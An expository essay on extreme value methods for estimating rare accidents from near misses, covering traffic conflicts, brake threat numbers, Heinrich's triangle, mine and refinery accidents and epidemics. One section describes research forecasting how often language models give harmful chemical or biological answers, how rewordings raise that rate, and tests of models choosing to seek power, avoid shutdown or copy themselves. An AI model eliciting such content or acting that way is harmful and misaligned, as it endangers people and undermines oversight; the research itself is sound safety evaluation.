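*Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, by Songchitruksa and Tarko, describes in detail the founding study they published in 2006. They filmed 16 junctions with traffic lights for eight hours each and measured the gaps between crossing vehicles. The two image-detection systems they tried were not accurate enough, so they went through the video frame by frame. They dropped four junctions that had too few short gaps.

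For the other 12, they fitted an extreme value distribution to the one to three shortest gaps in each 15-minute period. This is the block maxima method, which is closely related to peaks over threshold. They let the distribution shift with the number of gaps under 4.5 seconds in each period and, at some junctions, with the traffic volume. They then compared the predictions with four years of police records of daytime right-angle crashes, which they had not used in the fit.

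| Site | Actual crashes in four years | Predicted | 95% interval for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97901 | 18 | 36 | 0 to 850 |
| 87909 | 7 | 10 | 0 to 657 |
| 97903 | 7 | 387 | 4 to 1,981 |
| 97905 | 7 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 87906 | 6 | 6 | 0 to 169 |
| 97911 | 4 | 0 | 0 to 253 |
| 87907 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 0 |
| 87915 | 3 | 1.4 | 0 to 44 |
| 87905 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 291 |
| 87933 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 to 100 |
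| 97920 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.002 |
| 87930 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 112 |

Nine of the 12 actual counts lie inside the 95% intervals around the predictions, but most of these intervals are so wide that almost any count would. Songchitruksa and Tarko also put a Poisson interval around each actual count, and seven of the 12 predictions fell inside the corresponding interval.

They call the relationship between predicted and actual crashes promising. If site 97903 is left out, the correlation is 0.93, and the predictions add up to 53 crashes against an actual 51. This is less impressive than it looks. Much of the correlation comes from site 97901, and without that site too it falls to about 0.64. The total is close only because the excess at 97901 cancels the shortfall elsewhere. The typical error over the 11 sites was 6.0 crashes, whereas someone who simply assigned every site the average count of 4.6 would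 have had a typical error of 4.8. (That person would have needed the crash records, of course, and the point of the method is to do without them.)

One of the model's two worst failures was at site 97903, where traffic often backed up into the junction and cars crawled through the queue with other cars close behind them on the crossing road. These gaps were very short but not very dangerous. The model treated a one-second gap in a traffic jam the same as a one-second gap behind a driver who has run a red light, which is much riskier. Songchitruksa and Tarko had already removed the slowest-moving fifth of the gaps at this site, but they were unwilling to remove every gap of this kind because that would have implied that a congested junction was safe.

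At site 97905, the gaps grew longer in the afternoon rush hour, when they should have shrunk. It was raining from four until six, and drivers had probably become more careful. That wet afternoon was a large part of the eight-hour sample, so the model predicted no crashes at a junction that had seven in four years.

Longer recordings would help with the rain, though not with the queue. In simulations, Songchitruksa and Tarko found that a few weeks of filming would give intervals about as narrow as those from three years of crash records. That would help an engineer who has just changed a junction judge much sooner whether it is now safer.

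### Longer records and better sensors

Later researchers have tested the method on other roads. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* applies block maxima and peaks over threshold to post-encroachment times from 4,189 lane changes, and relates the results to lane-change crashes. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson used a 250,000 km field test and found their estimates reasonable compared with crash statistics for rear-end collisions.

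That second result shows what the method can add to counting collisions. If a fleet drives 250,000 km without a collision, the Poisson bound excludes only rates above 3/250,000, or one collision per 83,000 km. Car makers need to demonstrate far lower rates before they let a vehicle drive itself, and *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (2017) points out that doing so by counting collisions would require driving extreme distances.

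Measuring the gaps is also much easier now than it was in Indiana. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews recent work with drones, street cameras and the sensors on automated vehicles. In one of the studies it covers, Anis and colleagues (2025) used times to collision from automated vehicles on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to estimate crash risk in real time. Their hierarchical model shared information between roads, as the drilling model did between companies. In 2026 they extended the work to whole corridors and added near misses with roadside structures.

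Better sensors reduce the random error in these estimates, but they don't solve the problem of the queue at site 97903, which requires a better score.

### Why the choice of score changes the answer

Time to collision doesn't measure how hard a crash would be to avoid. If a car is heading for a stationary one at 18 km/h with a time to collision of 1 second, the driver can stop in time by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle, and so is in little danger. At 90 km/h, with the same time to collision, the driver would have to brake at 12.5 metres per second squared. A car on a dry road can manage perhaps 8, so the driver can no longer avoid the crash by braking.

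The brake threat number measures this directly. It is the braking a driver needs divided by the braking the car can deliver, so it is about 0.3 in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Once it passes 1, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, so the number reaches this critical value before the impact.

Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson compared the two kinds of score in 2016 and found the one tied to an unavoidable collision more robust. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, reached the same conclusion from a larger body of work on rear-end collisions. One likely reason is that many of the shortest times to collision occur at low speed, so the tail describes slow traffic better than it describes crashes. Another is that drivers brake harder as the gap closes, which changes the shape of the curve where the analyst needs it to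 be smooth. A score that ends when a collision becomes unavoidable doesn't have to describe what happens afterward.

The scale matters even when two scores rank every event in the same order. For example, if an analyst used 1 divided by the time to collision, a collision would have a score of infinity, and every fitted curve would give it a probability of zero.

A driver who can no longer stop in time may still be able to swerve, so an analyst who counts every brake threat number above 1 as a crash will probably overestimate the crash rate somewhat. For a safety test, overestimating the rate is better than underestimating it.

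*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies the brake threat number to field data from Volvo cars, using several criteria to choose the threshold. Choosing a threshold is still difficult here, as elsewhere. Åsljung found that several automatic fitting methods all worked well, but that those that gave more weight to the most extreme data could lead to different conclusions.

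### Forecasting the rare outputs of language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude, chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and answer it once. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal, even if the model will answer some of these requests when a company's users send it billions of queries a day.

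For a language model, the useful score is the probability that a query produces a harmful output, which *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the query's elicitation probability, p. Two queries can both be refused in a test even though one is a thousand times more likely than the other to produce a harmful output next time. Unlike a traffic gap, p has no value at which the accident must happen; a query with p = 0.5 produces the harmful output half the time.

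Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, forecast the worst query in a large set from a small one:

1. Estimate p for each of m test queries, and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A probability of one in a million becomes −2.6, and 50% becomes 0.37.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
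4. For n future queries, set S to 1/n. The score that about one query in n will exceed is Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert back to a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

The straight line corresponds to the exponential case (ξ = 0) of the generalised Pareto distribution, applied to ψ. Jones and colleagues assume ξ = 0 instead of estimating it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. If, for simplicity, we draw the line through just these two points, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds.

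| Number of queries | p of the worst query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would probably see nothing wrong. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to succeed about one time in 60.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 pieces of dangerous information about chemical and biological substances. For each, they had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries designed to draw the information out. They made forecasts from sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on held-out sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful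 sentence.

The comparison method, the log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all m scores instead of a line to the top ten. Errors in the table are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the estimate is off by a factor of ten.

| Result | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query's p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
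| Average error for the share of queries above a set p | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The second row matters most for safety, because a company is more likely to release a model it should have fixed if the forecast is too low. An unbiased method would be too low half the time. The line is too low less often than that, and the baseline more often. Like a fit with the threshold set too low, the baseline fits the many ordinary queries at the expense of the few that matter. More data didn't fix this. When the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the baseline's error in the third row rose from 3.3 to 4.0, while the line's error fell slightly.

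The line's forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. These are good results for an extrapolation of that length, but the misses can be very large. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, then the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these misses probably involve probabilities too small to matter in practice, since the average error in p itself was below 0.02.

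Ten points are very few for fitting a tail, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast depends on which queries happen to be in the test. With ten points, one standard error in the slope is roughly a third of its value. In the example above, an error of that size would move the forecast for 100,000 queries from 1.7% to about 0.5% or 4%, depending on the direction of the error.

They also tested the method on choices that a model might make for itself. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one answer had the model seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and varied the instructions that set the model's role, such as a sales or medical assistant. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. A developer would need a forecast when no instruction in the test had pushed the probability of the bad answer above one half, and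 in those cases the average error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. That is a much smaller advantage, and a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reliably predict what it would do in a real task.

### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude score, because a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. Counting all of these wordings requires sampling many answers to each query, which takes a lot of compute when p is one in 10,000.

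Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that refuses less often, and they collect answers from that version. A second program, the judge, marks each answer as harmful (h = 1) or harmless (h = 0). They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe one:

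estimated p = average of h × (probability under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe model)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives it one time in 10. In 1,000 samples, the original would probably produce no harmful answers and the unsafe version about 100. If each of those 100 has a weight of 1/1,000, the average over all 1,000 samples is 0.0001, which is the original model's actual rate. In tests on open models, the method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and produced matching estimates.

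Their plain sampling also shows how little we can learn from a single answer. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and its most likely answer complied with the request in 1.6% of cases. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

Small changes in wording could also change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's probability of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

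To predict the risk from queries not yet seen, they use the share F(τ) of test queries whose p is at most some level τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then

1 − F(τ)^n

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds τ, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1,000) that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it. When F was estimated from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, the formula reliably predicted the risk in the remaining 70%.

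This test is easier than the one Jones and colleagues set themselves. The second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas theirs was at least ten times as large. The 25 versions of each request were also split at random, so nearly every request in the second group had a different version in the first. The importance sampling seems to be the stronger contribution, because it gives anyone who forecasts as Jones and colleagues do a better score to start from.

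Both methods forecast outputs, but not what people would do with them. To estimate how many deaths a harmful answer might cause, an analyst would need something like the event trees that engineers use for reactors.

### What has to stay the same

All these forecasts depend on the sampled events coming from the same population as future events, and on the path from a close call to an accident staying the same.

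The observations at site 97905 did not meet the first condition, because eight hours that included two hours of afternoon rain did not represent four years of traffic. For language models, Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so they studied only the effect of increasing the number of queries. They note that real adversaries adapt their queries to the model, and that people put models to new uses as the models improve. The rewordings show how much this could matter, since a test made up of first attempts would be a poor guide to the success of attackers who try 25 versions and keep the best.

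The second condition is harder to check, because the sample can look normal even when the condition fails. Åsljung's validation used human drivers, who nearly always see the car in front and sometimes brake late. Late braking produces events ranging from mild close calls to collisions. An automated car could fail in another way. Åsljung gives the example of a camera system that cannot classify a type of object because it was missing from the training data. A car with that system might keep a safe distance from every vehicle for months and then drive into such an object without braking. An analyst could not have predicted the crash from the car's earlier brake threat numbers, however many they had collected.

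Monitoring after release helps with the first condition. Åsljung, in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposes tracking near collisions continuously in cars on the road. In a hypothetical development case, this greatly reduced the risk from releasing an unsafe function, compared with waiting for actual collisions. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries for the same purpose. The sample then comes from the population of interest and changes with it. But such monitoring can only detect dangers that produce close calls first, so someone still has to check whether the close calls and the accidents have the same causes.

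## Checking that near misses share causes with disasters

The belief that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in the American insurance industry and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 cause no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Safety managers draw these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many companies use the triangle to justify near-miss reporting.

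People have read two claims into the triangle. One is that major injuries always make up about the same share of accidents. The other, the common-cause hypothesis, is that whatever causes minor accidents also causes major ones. In *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, Wright (2002) reviewed studies presented as tests of the common-cause hypothesis and found that several had tested only the first claim.

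### Why a stable ratio is not enough

Suppose a building firm normally has 29 minor injuries a year, all cuts from handling materials, and one major injury, a fall from scaffolding. In years when the firm does twice as much work, both numbers double, so the ratio stays at 29 to 1. Then the firm buys better gloves. In a normal year there are now only 10 cuts, but still one fall. A manager who trusted the ratio would have expected major injuries to drop by about two-thirds as well. The ratio had been stable only because both kinds of injury depended on the amount of work.

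Real ratios also vary widely. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies and found 10 minor injuries and 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. A West German estimate was 70,000 near accidents for each death. Wright points out that railway maintenance workers tend to be either killed or narrowly missed, with little in between.

The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book rejected the idea that minor and severe injuries share causes. (Heinrich died in 1962, so his co-authors were presumably responsible.) It noted that over 40 years the frequency of American workplace injuries fell by 80%, but deaths and permanent total disabilities fell by only 67%, so an injury became about 1.65 times as likely to be one of these worst cases. Handling materials caused 25% of temporary disabilities but only 6% of the worst cases. Electricity caused 13% of the worst cases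 and almost none of the milder ones.

Wright objects that this confuses the ratio with the causes. "Electricity" describes what hurt someone, but it doesn't explain why the worker touched a live wire. That explanation matters for preventing accidents, but the 1980 figures still count against using the average ratio to estimate their frequency. An analyst who applied it to handling injuries would predict about four times too many of the worst cases.

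If a cause accounts for the same share of minor and severe accidents, its ratio of minor to severe accidents matches the overall ratio. For example, if poor training causes 25% of 1,000 minor accidents and 25% of 40 severe ones, its ratio is 250 to 10, the same as the overall 1,000 to 40. If it causes a larger share of the severe accidents than of the minor ones, the accidents it causes are more likely than average to be severe. So an analyst who wants to know whether minor accidents can stand in for severe ones should compare the mix of causes at each level of severity.

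### Comparing the causes

Heinrich compared the causes of 50,000 accidents and found a similar mix among major injuries, minor injuries and harmless accidents. But he assigned only one cause to each accident, choosing the one that was easiest to prevent. That rule would tend to produce the same few causes at every level of severity.

Two later studies from Finland suggest that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes. Salminen and colleagues (1992) assigned 14 possible factors to 99 serious accidents, 20 of them fatal, and reported that the factors differed significantly between the fatal and non-fatal ones. Work habits made up 17% of the factors in non-fatal accidents and 11% in fatal ones. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) studied manufacturing and construction, and found that the death rate among builders rose after construction declined. They concluded that fatal accidents have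 their own causes. Wright replies that they had data on hours, employment and accident numbers, but none on causes. This criticism is fair, but their result is still evidence against using the number of ordinary accidents to predict deaths.

Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998) compared the causes of 371 errors and near misses in blood transfusion. They found no significant difference between near misses and actual errors among events that had harmed a patient or could have, but they did find one among events with no potential for harm. This suggests that analysts should ignore near misses that could never have hurt anyone, though the study used a strict significance level (0.001) and could have missed real differences.

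Wright's own test, which she later published with Tjerk van der Schaaf, used 240 incidents from one British railway company. Seventeen had caused death or injury, 25 had caused damage, and 198 were near misses. She classified the incidents' 750 causes using a list of 21 factors, then compared each factor's share of the causes at the three levels of severity. Only training, procedures, and knowledge-based errors (which people make when they misjudge an unfamiliar problem) differed significantly, and all three were more common in the incidents that caused death or injury. Wright called this qualified support for the hypothesis.

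Even those three differences may be due to how the company investigated. Fatal accidents led to formal inquiries, while staff reported many of the near misses confidentially. A driver who reports a near miss may not think to mention poor training, whereas investigators would look for it.

However, the test could easily have missed real differences. The 17 serious incidents supplied only 78 causal factors, and Wright used a stricter significance level than usual because she made so many comparisons. If an immediate cause made up 5% of the factors in near misses and damage but 10% in deaths and injuries, the test had only about one chance in five of detecting the difference. At the usual 5% level, two of her four broad categories of cause would also have differed significantly. The result is therefore consistent with shared causes but doesn't establish them.

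Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, made a similar comparison for Dutch trains that had passed a red signal, and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses. But comparing causes one at a time can't show how they combine. Tired drivers and badly placed signals might each be common in near misses, yet rarely occur together except in accidents. For this or a similar reason, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, state the common cause hypothesis in terms of networks of factors, which seems a better version of it.

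### Predicting deaths in mines

A larger body of evidence concerns prediction. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death. Because deaths are rare, these odds are almost the same as the probability.

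| Incident in the previous year | Effect on the odds of a death | Effect after allowing for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | × 1.10 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | × 1.19 | × 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Larger mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths, so much of the effect in the middle column is due to size. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked, ordinary injuries no longer helped to predict deaths, but events without injury still did. The reporting rules may explain this. Mines have to report roof falls, explosions and long-burning fires even when nobody gets hurt, and about three-quarters of the events without injury were falls of the roof or the rock face, which can easily kill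 someone.

This fits the common-cause hypothesis quite well, but Yorio and Moore did not compare causes. They also left the type of mine out of their model. Underground mines have roof falls, which gravel pits don't, so some of the effect may just reflect that underground mining is more dangerous.

The results also depended on how they sorted injuries. When they grouped mines by total lost or restricted working days and adjusted for hours worked, mines with more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the following year compared with mines that had none. Mines with 1 to 16 days had no higher odds. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up using the same agency's records, also found, with caveats, that less severe incidents can predict deaths in the next year.

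Fred Manuele, a prominent critic of the triangle, argued in 2011 that fatal accidents often happen without warning from lesser ones, and that cutting minor accidents does not cut severe ones in proportion. In the mine data, lesser accidents predict fatal ones only on average, and a mine with a clean record can still have a death. The data also support his second point, because Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio of minor to severe accidents.

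Yorio and Moore write that reducing lesser incidents should reduce deaths by some unknown amount, but that goes further than their evidence. A badly run mine could have more minor injuries and more deaths without one leading to the other, in which case a campaign against minor injuries might not reduce deaths.

### The Texas City refinery explosion

Andrew Hale, a safety researcher, found that almost all the injuries that kept people off work at one Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around the site or using the stairs. In 1993 Tinline and Wright found little or no correlation between such injuries and leaks of dangerous material at chemical plants.

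On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a drum with a stack open to the air, spilled from the top of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had relied on the refinery's low rate of personal injuries as an indicator of safety. But personal injuries mostly depend on things like handrails, gloves and how people lift heavy objects, while the chance of overfilling a tower depends on level gauges, alarms, maintenance and start-up procedures. A refinery can improve the first group for years, and so lower its injury rate, while neglecting the second.

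The injury statistics at Texas City did not include the relevant near misses. The Board found that the same stack had released flammable vapour eight times in roughly the decade before the explosion. Each time, the main thing missing for an explosion was a source of ignition. Counting these releases would have given an analyst evidence about the risk of an explosion, which counts of minor injuries did not provide.

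Hale's solution is to draw a separate triangle for each kind of event. A leak of flammable gas would go in a triangle with an explosion at the top, and a slip on the stairs in one topped by a broken neck. This seems clearly right, and it keeps the useful part of Heinrich's idea, since he based his ratio on accidents of the same kind.

### When the number of reports misleads

Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American airlines in 2000 and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had passenger death rates that were no higher, and if anything slightly lower. One possible reason is that some careful airlines record more of what goes wrong. The evidence is weak, because even a large airline may go a decade without a fatal crash, so chance has a big effect on the death rates. But it suggests that passengers shouldn't choose an airline by its number of non-fatal incidents.

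The number of reports is the number of near misses multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose an airline has 200 near misses a year and its pilots report 20% of them, which gives 40 reports. The airline then promises not to punish anyone who reports, and the share rises to 40%. If near misses meanwhile fall to 150, pilots will file 60 reports, 50% more than before, even though there were 25% fewer near misses.

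Pilots face different incentives depending on where they report. Tamuz describes two American systems that could receive a report of the same near collision. The aviation regulator ran one and could take action against a pilot based on the pilot's own report. The other offered limited immunity. She concludes that changes in the number of voluntary reports do not reliably indicate changes in safety. Computers that track the distance between aircraft give more reliable counts but are less useful for finding out why the aircraft came too close.

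Some near misses never enter the records. Air traffic controllers did not report one near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport because it fell outside the formal definition of an operational error. Wright found that on British railways "near miss" meant a near collision between a train and a trespasser or vehicle, so the companies had no proper way to record other kinds. A higher threshold can fix the problem of small events missing from disaster records, but not this one, since even an event that could have killed hundreds may go unrecorded if it doesn't fit a category.

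People who do report may also exaggerate. Railway staff using Wright's reporting system rated a third of the incidents as potentially fatal when asked how bad the consequences could have been. She suggests that staff wanted the reports taken seriously, or imagined everything going wrong at once.

Like the false alarms of nuclear attack, a near miss on the railways can be evidence of danger or of working safeguards. A train that passes a red signal may be stopped by an automatic brake, which shows that the brake works, or it may stop only because the driver happened to look up, with no other safeguard in place. Both events would add one to the yearly total of near misses, so each incident report needs to record what prevented the accident.

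### Borrowing only within a cause

An analyst can avoid much of this trouble by sorting events before using them:

1. Decide on the severe outcome, and write down each path that could lead to it.
2. Classify all events by cause, severe and minor alike. Use the same list of causes and, as far as possible, the same depth of investigation. Have a second person classify a sample independently. (In Wright's trial, two people agreed on 78% of their codes.)
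3. For each cause, divide the number of severe events by the number of minor ones.
4. Keep the causes that have already produced the severe outcome, or that could do so by one of the written paths. "It could have been worse" is not a path.
5. Estimate the rate separately for each remaining cause, and add up the results.

The invented record shows how much this can matter. Suppose its 1,000 events have three kinds of cause.

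| Cause | At least 10 deaths | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths | Share of events that reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport accidents | 700 | 35 | 0 | 5% |
| Industrial accidents | 200 | 40 | 4 | 20% |
| Epidemics | 100 | 25 | 6 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The totals still have a tail exponent of 1, so they don't reveal the problem. But a transport accident can't kill a million people, because no vehicle carries that many and no crash affects a large enough area. Suppose the analyst also finds no way for an industrial accident to kill a million people. That leaves the epidemics, whose tail exponent is only about 0.6. Extrapolating from them alone gives 100 × (1,000,000/10)^(−0.6), or 0.1 events in 40 years. This is 0.0025 a year, ten times the original estimate. The original estimate was lower because transport accidents, which don't contribute to this risk,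 made up most of the record.

The new estimate is less precise because it uses 100 events instead of 1,000. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.0006 to 0.01 a year, a factor of four either way. That is still entirely above the old interval of 0.00012 to 0.0005, which was narrow because the old estimate included bus crashes as evidence about epidemics.

The analyst should choose the categories before looking at the ratios, because a record split in enough ways will contain a few alarming groups by chance. Finer categories also quickly reduce precision. If the analyst kept only one type of epidemic and had 20 events left, the uncertainty factor would be about 20. Splitting a category is therefore worthwhile only when there is a definite reason to think its members can reach different sizes.

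## When a new mechanism changes only the largest events

Sorting events by cause works only for causes that have already produced some. A new cause that has produced none is missing from the record, and it doesn't change the number of events from other causes. For example, a fireworks factory that opens on the edge of a town could one day cause an enormous fire, but its opening wouldn't change the town's record of kitchen fires.

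### The change as a mixture

Suppose a share ε of events now comes from a new mechanism that produces only severities above some level v. All other events follow the old distribution. The chance that an event exceeds severity x is then

(1 − ε) × (old chance of exceeding x) + ε × (new mechanism's chance of exceeding x)

and the last factor is 1 for every x below v. This is the simplest kind of top-only change. Every event below v still comes from the old distribution, so an analyst could collect a million of them, fit α to five decimal places, and learn nothing about what the new mechanism does.

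Events above v do carry information, but there may not be any yet. This puts a ceiling on the power of every possible test. In a sample of n events, the chance that none comes from the new mechanism is (1 − ε)^n, and such a sample looks exactly like one from the old distribution, so a test at the 5% level gives an alarm only 5% of the time. Even a test that never missed a new-mechanism event in the sample would therefore have a power of at most

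5% + 1 − (1 − ε)^n

In the invented record n is 1,000. If one event in 10,000 comes from the new mechanism, the ceiling is about 15%. Nearly ten of those 15 percentage points are the chance that the new mechanism has already struck during the 40 years. If its events all kill more than a million people, nobody needs a statistical test to notice one. (If the mechanism appeared only halfway through the record, the ceiling is about 10%.)

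If a new mechanism turns 1 in 10,000 of the 25 events a year into a million-death event, it adds 0.0025 such events a year, ten times the extrapolated rate of 0.00025. By the rule of three (3/T), ruling out that added rate would take about 1,200 years without a million-death event.

| Share of events from the new mechanism, ε | Ceiling on power with 1,000 events | Million-death events added per year | Quiet years needed to exclude it |
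|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 68% | 0.025 | 120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 15% | 0.0025 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% | 0.00025 | 12,000 |

Even the mechanism in the last row would double the extrapolated rate.

Including smaller events adds power to detect general changes, but it does not raise the ceiling for a new mechanism that changes only the largest events. If the analyst lowered the threshold to 1 death and the power law held, n would rise to 10,000, but the new mechanism's share would fall to 1 in 100,000. The expected number of new-mechanism events would still be 0.1, so the ceiling would still be 15%.

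A milder change is also hard to detect. Suppose α falls from 1.0 to 0.8 in the second half of the record, but only above 1,000 deaths. Million-death events become four times as frequent. The test that compares the two halves with a threshold of 10 deaths had 94% power when α fell to 0.8 at all sizes. Now only about five of the 500 events in the second half are large enough to be affected. The change shifts the average logarithm by about 0.0025, while the chance error in the difference between halves is about 0.06, so the power drops to 5%, the same as the false alarm rate. Raising the threshold to 1,000 deaths increases the power only to 6%.

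### Outbreaks that look the same until one keeps growing

The mixture is artificial because it assumes that the new mechanism has no small events. Infectious disease gives an exact case in which small events occur but provide no warning.

Suppose a disease reaches a town now and then from outside. Each person who catches it infects a random number of others, which follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. If R is below 1, every outbreak dies out. If R is above 1, some die out by luck and the rest keep growing. (In a real town growth slows once the disease runs short of people to infect, but by then there is an epidemic.)

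To find the chance that an outbreak ends after exactly s cases, note that those s people must infect s − 1 others between them, which is everyone in the outbreak except the first case. The total number infected by s people is Poisson with mean Rs, so the chance of getting s − 1 is e^(−Rs) × (Rs)^(s−1)/(s−1)!. This includes sequences in which the outbreak would have ended sooner, for instance because the first person infected nobody. A standard counting argument shows that on average one sequence in s keeps going until the last case. Dividing by s gives

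chance of exactly s cases = e^(−Rs) × (Rs)^(s−1)/s!

The parts that contain R are e^(−Rs) × R^(s−1), which equals (R e^(−R))^s/R. Two diseases with the same value of R e^(−R) therefore differ only in the factor 1/R, which is the same for every size. R e^(−R) rises until R is 1 and then falls, so each value of R above 1 has a matching value below 1 that gives the same R e^(−R). For example, R e^(−R) is 0.3614 both when R is 1.2 and when R is about 0.8236.

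Each outbreak size is thus 0.8236/1.2, or 0.686, times as likely when R is 1.2 as when R is 0.82. Every outbreak ends when R is 0.82, so the chances of all the sizes add up to 100%. They add up to 68.6% when R is 1.2, because the remaining 31.4% of introductions grow without limit.

| Cases in the outbreak | R = 0.82 | R = 1.2, all introductions | R = 1.2, only those that die out |
|---|---|---|---|
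| 1 | 43.9% | 30.1% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 10.9% | 15.9% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 5.9% | 8.6% |
| 4 or more, then ends | 31.7% | 21.7% | 31.7% |
| Grows without limit | 0% | 31.4% | – |

An analyst with data on many finished outbreaks would find an average size of 5.7 cases for either disease. Dividing infections by cases gives an estimate for R of (5.7 − 1)/5.7, or 0.82, even if the true R is 1.2. Tracing who infected whom in finished outbreaks alone doesn't help either, because those are the outbreaks in which people happened to infect fewer others. If the disease mutated and R rose from 0.82 to 1.2, the number of small outbreaks would fall by 31%, but an analyst could infer the change from that fall only if they knew how often the disease arrives.

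The analyst can tell the two diseases apart by whether any outbreak becomes large. If R is 1.2, ten introductions all die out with probability 0.686^10, or 0.023, so ten small outbreaks and no large one are fairly good evidence for 0.82. Eight would be enough at the 5% level. The analyst needs more introductions when R is closer to 1. At 1.05, only 9.4% of introductions take off, so it would take 31. A single large outbreak is strong evidence for 1.2. When R is 0.82, about one introduction in 350 reaches 100 cases, so an outbreak of that size is over a hundred times more probable under an R of 1.2.

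This result is more hopeful than the 1,200 quiet years, but only because the dangerous disease takes off so often. The sizes of the small outbreaks did not contribute to the result.

### A heatwave above the fitted limit

In late June 2021 a heatwave killed hundreds of people in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. Many places broke their all-time temperature records by more than 5°C, according to *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021*, and Canada's national record rose by 4.6°C to 49.6°C.

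The usual statistical method gave such a heatwave a probability of zero. Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023), in *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, fitted an extreme value distribution to the region's hottest five days in each year from 1950 to 2020. The fitted ξ was negative, so the distribution had an upper limit, which was 33.6°C for the daily maximum averaged over the region. The heatwave exceeded that limit. Even when the method allowed for global warming, the probability was zero or nearly zero, depending on how it did so.

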